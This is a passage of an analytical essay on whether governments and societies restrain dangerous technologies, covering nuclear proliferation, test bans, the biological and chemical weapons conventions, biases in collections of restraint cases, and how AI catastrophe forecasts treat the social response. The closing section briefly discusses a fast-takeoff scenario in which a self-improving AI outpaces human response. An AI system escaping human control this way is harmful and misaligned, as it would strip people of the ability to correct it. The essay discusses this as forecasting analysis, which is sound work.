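Weapons are the hardest test for social shaping because a country that gives up a weapon its enemy keeps may lose a war, whereas giving up leaded petrol costs it only a little money. If fear of catastrophe has restrained governments even in weapons, competition limits their choices less than a determinist would expect.

### How far nuclear weapons spread

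In March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, answered that "unless we are successful" there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. There were six in 1970, counting China and Israel, and seven in 1975 if India's 1974 test counts. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

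Kennedy's warning about nuclear proliferation was conditional, but *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes it with an ellipsis in place of the words "unless we are successful". Without those words, the warning looks like a prediction that failed.

Secret intelligence estimates are a better test of what informed people expected, because analysts wrote them for officials and had less reason to alarm anyone. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) collects the American ones. In 1957 analysts were nearly certain that more countries would get the bomb within a decade and that international control would become harder. They thought Sweden would probably build one and gave Japan an even chance. France, China and Israel all built weapons in that time, but Sweden and Japan never did.

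In their June 1963 estimate, three months after Kennedy's warning, the analysts expected no widespread proliferation over the next ten years. They also expected Israel to try to build a weapon unless outside pressure deterred it, according to the Wilson Center's copy of the estimate. Both judgements were right, but the next year's estimate was worse on Israel. Burr (2012), in *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*, reports that analysts gave India a better than even chance of building a bomb but thought Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided. The 1957 estimate therefore partly fits Schubert's idea of sleepwalk bias, while the later ones hardly fit it.

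Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) finds that some 31 countries at least explored nuclear weapons, 17 launched a programme, and 10 acquired weapons they could deliver. About two-thirds of the countries that explored the idea never got the bomb, which supports Maas, but 59 per cent of those that launched a programme succeeded.

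Maas also writes of "dozens" of voluntarily cancelled programmes, but Bleek's figures don't support that. At most seven countries launched a programme without getting a weapon. South Africa, which built a small arsenal and then destroyed it, brings the total to eight. Not all of them stopped voluntarily. Iraq's programme ended after the country lost a war in 1991 and inspectors dismantled its equipment.

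The number of countries credited with nuclear restraint depends on the definitions used. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which extends Bleek's data to 2023, classifies a country as "considering" nuclear weapons if its leaders explored whether a bomb was possible and desirable but launched no dedicated programme. Some of these governments had little to give up. The dataset also leaves out Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which returned Soviet warheads to Russia in the 1990s, because they never had operational control of them. Most nuclear restraint has happened before a programme began, so forecasters should worry much more about a country with a dedicated programme than about one that is only exploring the option.

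### Why so few countries built the bomb

Cost explains little of the restraint shown by rich countries. In the June 1963 estimate, which The Black Vault has put online, analysts put the cost of a minimal nuclear programme at $140 million to $180 million up to the first explosion, and $20 million to $30 million a year after that. Even the higher figure was less than $1 billion in 2005 dollars. Missiles and advanced warheads cost far more, but the analysts thought eight countries besides France could afford a working nuclear force. They expected political and military considerations to matter more than wealth or technical skill.

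For American allies, the main consideration was probably whether the United States would protect them. The United States spent years looking for a nuclear role for West Germany within NATO so that it would not want a bomb of its own. According to Unredacted's *New Digital National Security Archive Document Collection Covers Nonproliferation Policy* (2019), solving this problem was essential to the breakthrough in the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations in 1966 and 1967. In 1961, American analysts thought Japan might build a bomb if it stopped trusting American guarantees.

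Sweden fits this explanation less well. It was neutral and close to the Soviet Union, and its armed forces wanted the bomb enough to run a secret research programme. Public opposition grew, the governing party split over the question, and the government gave up the option in the 1960s. Swedish officers may have counted on American help in a war, and a bomb would have taken money from the rest of the armed forces. But without the domestic opposition, Sweden might well have built one.

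The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers. Its other members accept inspections and promise not to build nuclear weapons. The treaty's effect is hard to measure because governments that don't want the bomb have the least reason to refuse to sign. NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* notes that Brazil and Argentina abandoned their programmes before accepting binding restraints. The treaty can't have caused such decisions, though it may have helped them last by reassuring each country about its neighbours. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew after violating the treaty.

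Foreign pressure also stopped some programmes. In the 1970s the United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for defence, to give up work that could have led to a bomb. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a civilian nuclear industry makes such pressure more effective, because it makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and, by creating dependence on foreign fuel and equipment, makes sanctions more damaging. Matthew Fuhrmann reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). Using data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements, he found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat.

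Both could be right about part of the process, since foreign help makes a bomb easier to build and also gives the helpers something to withdraw. Miller adds that governments created many of these obstacles because they feared nuclear power would spread the bomb, so he suggests the fear was partly a self-defeating prophecy. This is better evidence for Schubert than the fact that Kennedy's numbers were too high, because Miller identifies what people did and how it worked.

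In 1965 the US government's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation advised that a major effort could halt or slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but thought other countries were unlikely to abstain indefinitely if the two superpowers continued their arms race. The race continued for another twenty years, and most other countries still abstained. The committee was right that the effort was worthwhile, but too pessimistic about how much it could achieve while the largest arsenals were still growing.

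### Castle Bravo and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Nielsen (2026) writes in *Which Future?* that the designers expected a blast equal to 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would do nothing, turned into extra fuel.

Fallout drifted over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. Contaminated tuna reached Japanese markets, and more than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against the hydrogen bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime bomb project, publicly challenged the American account of the fallout. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from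 both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. By the end of the decade, researchers were finding radioactive strontium from the tests in milk and in children's teeth. Fallout was new, invisible and impossible to avoid, all qualities that Slovic later found to alarm people.

Even so, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not sign a test ban until August 1963, more than nine years after Castle Bravo. They had agreed on the danger much earlier, but not on how to detect cheating. Kennedy said in March 1963 that the two sides were still arguing about whether to allow seven inspections or three. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) records their view that a complete ban without adequate checks would be incompatible with national security. Distant instruments could detect an explosion in the air, but could not always tell a small underground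 one from an earthquake. The negotiators therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

Public protest was only one reason for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and Kennedy also wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. But protest helps explain why the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned the tests that caused fallout. By September 1963, when Kennedy asked the Senate to approve the treaty, more than 90 governments had signed it.

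The 1963 treaty did much more for public health than for disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after it than before. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground explosions, but only to 150 kilotons, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. That is about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. France and China refused to sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Because the ban had removed most of the harm that ordinary people could see, it also removed much of the pressure to end the remaining tests.

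Governments agreed in 1996 to ban all nuclear tests, after more than 2,000 nuclear explosions. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, writes in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the treaty has 188 signatures but is not in force because nine countries that must ratify it have not. Still, none of the five recognised nuclear powers has openly tested a weapon since the 1990s, and the last known test was North Korea's in 2017.

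A determinist could answer that the major powers no longer gain much from testing, since they have data from past explosions and can use computer simulations. Kimball agrees that more tests are technically unnecessary, but restraint is still not secure. The American government has accused China and Russia of secret low-yield tests, which both deny. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing, and Russia says it would follow. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to enforce the ban, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that a single test by a major power could set off a "domino effect". Even a false accusation may be enough to start one.

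### The biological and chemical weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. President Nixon had given up the American programme in 1969. His advisers thought that the country's nuclear weapons made biological weapons unnecessary, and that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help poorer countries. Members of the convention promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty provided no inspectors.

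The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that took formal responsibility for the Biological Weapons Convention. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug company. Biopreparat and its military partners eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and used new genetic engineering methods to try to make germs resist antibiotics. Meanwhile, biologists in the West were debating at Asilomar whether these methods were safe.

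In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Proof came only after senior scientists defected and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

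A forecaster who counted the 1972 treaty as an effective response would have been badly wrong. Governments had seen the danger and acted, but the treaty had little effect on the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme. It may even have made matters worse, since the United States had disarmed and other governments had less reason to look for a threat. Some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspectors neither side could reassure the other.

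The treaty did help by reinforcing the American decision and making germ weapons shameful enough that governments hid them instead of boasting about them. A government that hides a weapon can't openly recruit scientists to work on it or use it to threaten an enemy. Maas lists biological weapons among the programmes that governments slowed or limited, which is fair if it isn't taken to mean that they stopped.

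Governments had learned from this by the time they completed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them while international inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants that could make the weapons. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of these declared stocks in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline.

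Inspectors are better at confirming what a government declares than at finding what it hides. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and gave up a stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. In 2018, Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for poisoning the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent developed in a secret Soviet programme. These violations were serious but far smaller in scale than Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme.

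The chemical and biological weapons conventions differed in more than their provisions for inspection. Chemical weapons work poorly against a modern army with masks and protective suits, so the major powers gave up little of military value by banning them. They are also hard to hide because an army needs thousands of tonnes of them, whereas a biological programme can keep small samples in an ordinary-looking laboratory. A treaty to control a technology that leaves few traces would need more intrusive inspections than chemical weapons did. Governments tried for years to add inspections to the biological convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats.

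### Nuclear arms control in late 2026

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. In January 2026 it had 12,187, according to Kristensen and Korda. Most of that reduction followed the end of the Cold War, and treaties made it easier to verify and harder to reverse. But the number available for military use has started to rise again, by roughly 130 in a year.

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, as CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* explains. The two governments had extended it in 2021 with only days to spare, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear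 Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump rejected Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits. The American government wanted a new agreement that included China.

Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement included no steps to limit arsenals. Trump said that China had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons if China halted its build-up, and that this would be hard for him. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, which may leave some room for talks, but no negotiations on limits are under way.

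Some older safeguards have survived. The United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches and run centres that can exchange urgent messages at any hour. *From declaration to feasibility*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, notes that China has far fewer such arrangements with Russia and barely any with the United States. It suggests a three-way agreement on missile warnings as a realistic start. Such an agreement would make a war by mistake less likely, though it would not reduce the number of weapons.

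### Successful response or luck?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. An optimist can credit deterrence, treaties, safeguards and a growing taboo, while a pessimist can point to the near misses.

Nielsen writes that on at least two occasions a single person chose to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange. One was Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships were dropping small explosive charges to force the submarine to the surface, and the captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov is said to have calmed him down. The other was Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in September 1983 when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning.

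Nielsen's wording is too strong. Witnesses disagree about how close the submarine's captain came to firing, and one torpedo might not have led to a full-scale war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for confirmation from radar. But nobody had planned for either man's judgement, and someone else in his place might have acted differently. There were other false alarms, including one in 1979, when a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack.

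The long peace is weaker evidence than it seems. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, or for 77 years. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is p, the chance of avoiding one throughout is (1 − p)⁷⁷, the same formula as for missed discoveries.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
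| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 makes an annual risk of 5 per cent very hard to believe. But it favours a risk of 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only two to one, even though a nuclear war this century is unlikely at the lower risk and more likely than not at the higher. The true risk also changed from year to year, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in most of the 1990s. Survivorship bias weakens the evidence further, since the worst kind of war might leave nobody alive to study the record.

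Response and luck can also both help explain why nuclear war was avoided. The Cuban crisis led to a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow in 1963, and in the same period the United States began fitting electronic locks to its weapons in Europe to prevent unauthorised use. These measures plausibly reduced the chance that a later mistake would start a war, but the world still needed some luck in 1983. Governments kept many of these incidents secret, in Petrov's case until the 1990s, so only the people who knew about them could treat them as warnings, and the public could do little in response.

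### How well competition explains the record

Dafoe's military–economic adaptationism explains who built nuclear weapons better than it explains who did not. The United States feared a German bomb, the Soviet Union feared the American one, and China wanted to deter the United States. After China's test in 1964, American analysts thought that India might build a bomb in reply and that Pakistan would then follow, probably with Chinese help, all of which happened. A forecaster who predicted proliferation from rivalries alone would have done well in these cases.

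Governments' decisions to give up weapons also mostly fit the theory. The United States abandoned germ weapons when it had nuclear ones, the major powers destroyed chemical weapons that had little value against one another, and the 1963 treaty let them keep improving warheads underground. South Africa dismantled its bombs as the war on its borders and white minority rule were ending. No country has given up a nuclear arsenal of its own while facing a strong nuclear-armed enemy. New START also became harder to replace as a third rival built up its forces outside the treaty.

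Technological determinism has trouble explaining why many countries that could have built the bomb didn't. Determinists can answer that a powerful ally substitutes for a bomb, which fits West Germany and Japan. But governments negotiated these alliance guarantees partly to prevent proliferation, so determinists who give this answer concede a good deal to social shaping. The answer fits Sweden poorly because Sweden had no formal ally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that rivalry can also favour restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together during their own arms race because each wanted few other countries to have the bomb.

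Dafoe could reply that eighty years is a short time, and that Japan's restraint over guns lasted longer and still failed. A weakening of American security guarantees may be a better test. Polls in South Korea have for years found that most people want their country to have its own bomb. The country has the industry to build one and a nuclear-armed enemy next door, but a treaty obliges it not to. If South Korea lost American protection and still did not build a bomb, determinists would find that much harder to explain than Sweden's restraint.

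## What the collected historical cases can and cannot show

Leaded petrol, the ozone layer and the Swedish bomb are well-documented cases, but someone with a different thesis could have picked others. Several researchers have tried to address this by collecting more cases. Their collections are good evidence of what can happen. People also cite them as evidence of how often it happens, but for that purpose, how the researchers found the cases matters more than how many they collected.

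### How researchers found their cases

Matthijs Maas has the longest list. In comments on an online forum, he described about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, held it back or abandoned it after development. He said many still needed much more work. The list includes his ratings, which he calls subjective, of how strong the restraint was and how well each case would transfer to advanced AI.

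The examples in his Verfassungsblog essay vary widely. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anybody introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English inventors and investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned the mills. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb equal to 10 billion tons of TNT, which was never built, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet.

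If restraint means deciding to forgo something people had reason to want, only some of these cases qualify. Nobody decided against the flying shuttle, for example. Maas says that concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure explains only a few cases, while others resulted from infighting, cost or doubts about whether the technology would work. Far fewer than 160 cases are therefore relevant to Schubert's argument.

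AI Impacts counts only restraint motivated by concern about harm to others. It looks for candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then picks a promising one and works through a fixed set of questions about it. Its rule excludes the case of the flying shuttle, but also any case in which a government gives up a weapon for its own safety. Because AI Impacts searches for temptations that people resisted, it will not find the ones they gave in to, so its cases can't show how often people resist.

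The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) started from warnings instead of technologies. The agency asked experts on particular hazards to date the early warnings, trace what people did with the information, and describe the costs and benefits. Hansen and Tickner write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that all the cases in that volume were false negatives, meaning real dangers on which nobody acted despite a warning. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. A second volume followed in 2013 with 20 case studies, five of which illustrate the benefits of a quick response, according to PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk. Because the project mainly collected late responses, its cases can't show how often governments respond late.

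### How many alarms were false?

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner wrote their chapter for the 2013 volume to fill this gap. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation. They checked each case against current science. Only four met both of their conditions for a false alarm: a government had acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the risk did not exist.

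| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
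| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread. It stopped after about 40 million people, when a rare nerve disease appeared among those vaccinated. It also required warning labels on saccharin because the sweetener gave rats bladder cancer, by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for about twenty years. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided on extra maize planting for fear of a blight, which returned but did far less damage than the year before. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases, two of the 88, show a government needlessly holding back a technology, because the swine flu and maize programmes did not restrict one.

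Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. Their figures don't support this, because they searched for accusations of false alarm but made no matching search for missed dangers. Four of the 88 accusations held up, which is little evidence of what share of regulations were mistaken. Most of the accusations came from a handful of books. More than a quarter of the 88 appear in *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a catalogue from the American Council on Science and Health. Other critics had listed global warming as a false alarm, so many of the accusations were easy to reject.

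The definition also leaves out the harm a response can do. Nuclear power could hardly count as a false alarm under Hansen and Tickner's rules, because accidents and radioactive waste are real risks. But a response to a real risk can do more harm than good, as it probably did where coal replaced reactors.

Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who examined 31 public controversies over health hazards from 1948 to 1971. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, so 42 per cent were false, compared with less than 5 per cent for Hansen and Tickner. Much of the gap comes from definitions, because Mazur gave a verdict on every warning, whether or not a government had acted on it. If all of Hansen and Tickner's 32 uncertain cases were false alarms, their share would rise to 41 per cent.

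Mazur's sample is better in one respect, because he took the cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless instead of choosing them himself. Scientists have since changed their minds about many of those cases. He found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more often than warnings from officials or campaigners. The amount of press coverage made no difference.

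Still, with only 31 cases, the true share of valid warnings could be anywhere from about 41 to 74 per cent, even if the cases were a random sample. Lawless also included only warnings that became public controversies, which leaves out those that nobody noticed. Mazur asked whether the warnings were true, while Schubert's argument is about whether people act on them.

### Which way the biases run

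Abandoned technologies leave few records. Historians write about the weapons that armies built, while a rejected proposal may survive only as a memo in an archive. Maas infers that people underestimate how often others have held back from developing a technology, and he is probably right about the number of cases. But secrecy can also make restraint look more successful than it was. Until the Soviet germ weapons programme came to light, the treaty banning such weapons would have looked like a success in any collection of cases.

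Failures of control are also easy to remember, which makes people too pessimistic. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, finds that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Far fewer people have heard of the radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up. AI Impacts also points out that opponents of nuclear power often cite Fukushima, but that it is hard to tell how much vivid accidents like this one have changed policy and how much they are simply useful in an argument.

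Authors look for cases that suit their question, which can bias their collections in either direction. A reader of the European Environment Agency's volumes will think that governments usually act too late, while a reader of the American Council's catalogue will think that they panic. Maas's list makes restraint look common, and the failed bans that Barnett and colleagues cite make it look futile. These authors need not have been dishonest, since each began with an interest in one kind of outcome.

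The collections also contain few technologies with very large economic benefits. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that few technologies, if any, could ever have raised output tenfold, so there is very little history of regulating them. The nearest parallels are the inventions behind farming and the industrial revolution. Because most of the collected cases offered smaller gains, they will make restraint look easier than it would be for a technology expected to raise output that much.

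A further bias could make the past look too safe, because only survivors can study catastrophes. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) imagine a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 would have no eruption and 50 would survive one. Only 9 per cent of the 550 worlds where people remain would have an eruption in their past. Observers who took that share as the probability of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

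Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that humanity's long survival is itself evidence that such disasters are rare. He argues that the two effects cancel out, so the historical record is a fair guide. To illustrate, he imagines a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives are no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose them for their age. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence.

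The dispute matters little for disasters that people would probably survive. If humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving the eruption, 47 per cent of the surviving worlds would have one in their past, close to the true figure of 50 per cent. Most nuclear wars would leave somebody alive to study the record, so the shortness of the nuclear peace is a stronger reason to doubt it as evidence than survivorship is. But the diet example applies directly to the case collections, because most compilers chose their cases after they knew the outcomes.

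### The electric car

A project that failed because it didn't work, or because customers preferred something else, can look like restraint in hindsight. Readers of Maas's essay argued over one such case, the electric car. Maas wrote that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s but declined because people came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring.

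In a comment, Gietelink Oldenziel objected that batteries were a much more likely explanation, noting that the energy they store per unit of weight had risen about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader had linked the electric car's feminine image to its short journeys and lack of a hand crank. Gietelink Oldenziel asked for an estimate of how many sales this image could have prevented, and thought the effect was much too weak to be the explanation.

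Economic historians have a third explanation. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, used data on more than 36,000 American car models to study how manufacturers chose between engine types, and found that the slow spread of electricity grids was a key reason petrol won. Their model suggests that electric cars would have come out ahead, especially in cities, if the grids had arrived 15 or 20 years earlier. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, gives the electric share in the 20-year case as 68 to 79 per cent.

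Taalbi and Nielsen also give reasons to doubt the simple version of the battery argument. In Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, they write that early electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not relative to their performance, and could travel about 90 miles on a charge in the 1910s. By then, the industry had largely committed to petrol, and private utilities saw little profit in connecting households. The simulated history is less certain than the data behind it, because nobody can check how petrol cars would have improved if electric cars had competed more strongly. Taalbi and Nielsen think the most likely alternative was a mix of electric cars in cities and petrol cars in the countryside.

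The electric car is not a case of restraint under any of these explanations, because nobody gave it up out of concern about what it might do. If Taalbi and Nielsen are right, it is still good evidence against strong determinism, since which design won depended on when power companies and governments chose to build the grid.

Maas also warns about the opposite mistake. When a government drops a promising technology because of its risks, later observers may assume that it would never have worked. Correcting only one of these errors would bias the conclusions in the other direction. The best evidence is usually what the engineers and officials wrote at the time, before they knew that anyone would have to explain the decision.

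### When nine out of ten is not enough

Suppose that a perfect collection of cases showed that actors who can build a dangerous technology abstain 90 per cent of the time. If ten of them decide independently, the chance that all ten abstain is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead.

The harm from leaded petrol grows with use, so if each of ten equal countries had a 90 per cent chance of abstaining, expected pollution would fall by 90 per cent. But if a single user of a technology can cause a global disaster, the same rate of restraint leaves about a 65 per cent chance of at least one user, assuming the countries decide independently. For a 90 per cent chance that all ten abstain, each would need to abstain with a probability of about 99 per cent.

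The usual way of counting cases hides this difference, because one country's restraint counts as a success whatever the others do. Where one actor is enough to cause a catastrophe, a case should count as a success only if everyone able to build the technology abstained, and far fewer historical cases would meet that standard.

The 35 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the actors decide independently, which they rarely do. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a treaty holds. If it holds, each actor abstains with a probability of 99 per cent, and if it collapses, with a probability of 54 per cent. Each actor's overall chance of abstaining is still 90 per cent, but the chance that all ten abstain is now

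0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.54¹⁰ ≈ 0.72.

Dependence between the actors' decisions can also raise the chance that at least one of them goes ahead. An actor may want a technology more when everyone else has given it up, because it would then be the only owner. In the extreme case, exactly one of the ten always goes ahead, though nobody can predict which.

| How the ten actors decide | Chance that a given actor abstains | Chance that all ten abstain |
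|---|---|---|
| Exactly one always goes ahead | 90% | 0% |
| Independently | 90% | 35% |
| Under a treaty that usually holds | 90% | 72% |
| All make the same choice | 90% | 90% |

The rate of restraint alone is therefore a poor guide to the risk. A forecaster also has to know what connects the actors' decisions. Inspections and trade penalties can help sustain a treaty, and shared professional norms can have a similar effect without one. AI Impacts suggests that scientific communities may have more influence on what happens worldwide than national publics do, because their members work in many countries. But restraint can also collapse everywhere at once when decisions are connected. In the treaty example, somebody is almost certain to go ahead if the treaty fails.

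### What a better dataset would need

A better dataset would select warnings without regard to how they turned out, then trace what happened after each one. Researchers could, for example, collect every warning that a new technology could kill more than a million people from certain scientific journals and government reports over a fixed period. They would have to include the warnings that everybody ignored and the ones that now look silly.

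They would then code each warning before knowing what happened, recording the predicted outcome if nobody acted, how many actors could build the technology, what those actors stood to gain and what substitutes they had. They would also need to record how observers at the time expected governments and companies to respond, because sleepwalk bias can't be tested without that information. Years later, a different group would judge how real the danger was and what the response achieved.

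Old cases would be hard to code without hindsight, because anyone coding a warning about thalidomide already knows the outcome. Giving coders only documents from before the outcome, with the names removed, would help a little. Measuring restraint would also require a second population, of proposed technologies rather than warnings. Researchers could take every project that a military research agency considered in a given decade, along with its engineers' opinions on whether each would work. That would help separate workable projects the agency gave up from those that were never going to succeed.

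The cleanest method is to start with current warnings and wait. Researchers could add the 2024 warning about mirror bacteria to a dataset now, along with predictions of how governments will respond, and score those predictions in the 2040s. The results would come too late to inform decisions about AI in the next few years, and the dataset would probably still contain only a handful of technologies with which one actor could cause a global disaster.

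## What AI catastrophe forecasts assume about the social response

People who forecast a catastrophe from AI have argued since at least 2011 about whether society would notice the danger in time. Some early forecasters said little about voters or governments because they expected the decisive events to happen in secret and within weeks. Others expected years of visible progress, so they had to explain why people who could see the danger would still fail to stop it. Their explanations range from public indifference to rivalry between the United States and China. Evidence against one often doesn't weaken the others.

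### A takeoff too fast for anyone to respond

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett attributes the neglect of society's response largely to a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to imagine "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team of programmers has a new insight, works on it out of sight and builds an AI that can improve its own design. Each improvement helps the AI find the next, and it becomes far more intelligent than people within "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Forecasters call this a fast takeoff.

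A forecaster who believes this story can ignore the social response without having a low opinion of society, because the story allows a few weeks at most between the first visible sign and irreversible harm. For thalidomide, recombinant DNA and mirror life, the fastest major American measure came eleven months after a prominent warning, and a government ten times as fast would still need about five weeks. The forecast depends on this short interval, which is a technical assumption, so critics have to answer it on technical grounds.

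Barnett thinks the basement scenario, as Yudkowsky literally described it, now looks very unlikely. The leading AI companies need enormous data centres, and they have been selling their products to the public for years. But a long period of visible progress could still end in a fast takeoff.

An argument could also persuade people to act before the takeoff, just as one led scientists to warn about mirror life. Yudkowsky's prediction of disaster therefore depended on a separate reason to think people wouldn't act.

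### The fire alarm argument

MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay in which Yudkowsky gave his reason. He set up MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to study the danger. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people across all kinds of intellectual work.

Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. A student who was alone responded 75 per cent of the time. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 per cent of the time. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three ordinary students, and five of the groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had behaved as they would alone, the chance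 of at least one person in a group responding would have been

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98 per cent.

Only three groups in eight did. The students looked at one another to judge whether this was an emergency, and each saw two people trying to look calm.

Yudkowsky thinks the students held back more because they feared looking foolish than because they doubted there was a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everybody hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that there would be no such alarm for AGI before AGI existed, because experts would dispute every earlier sign.

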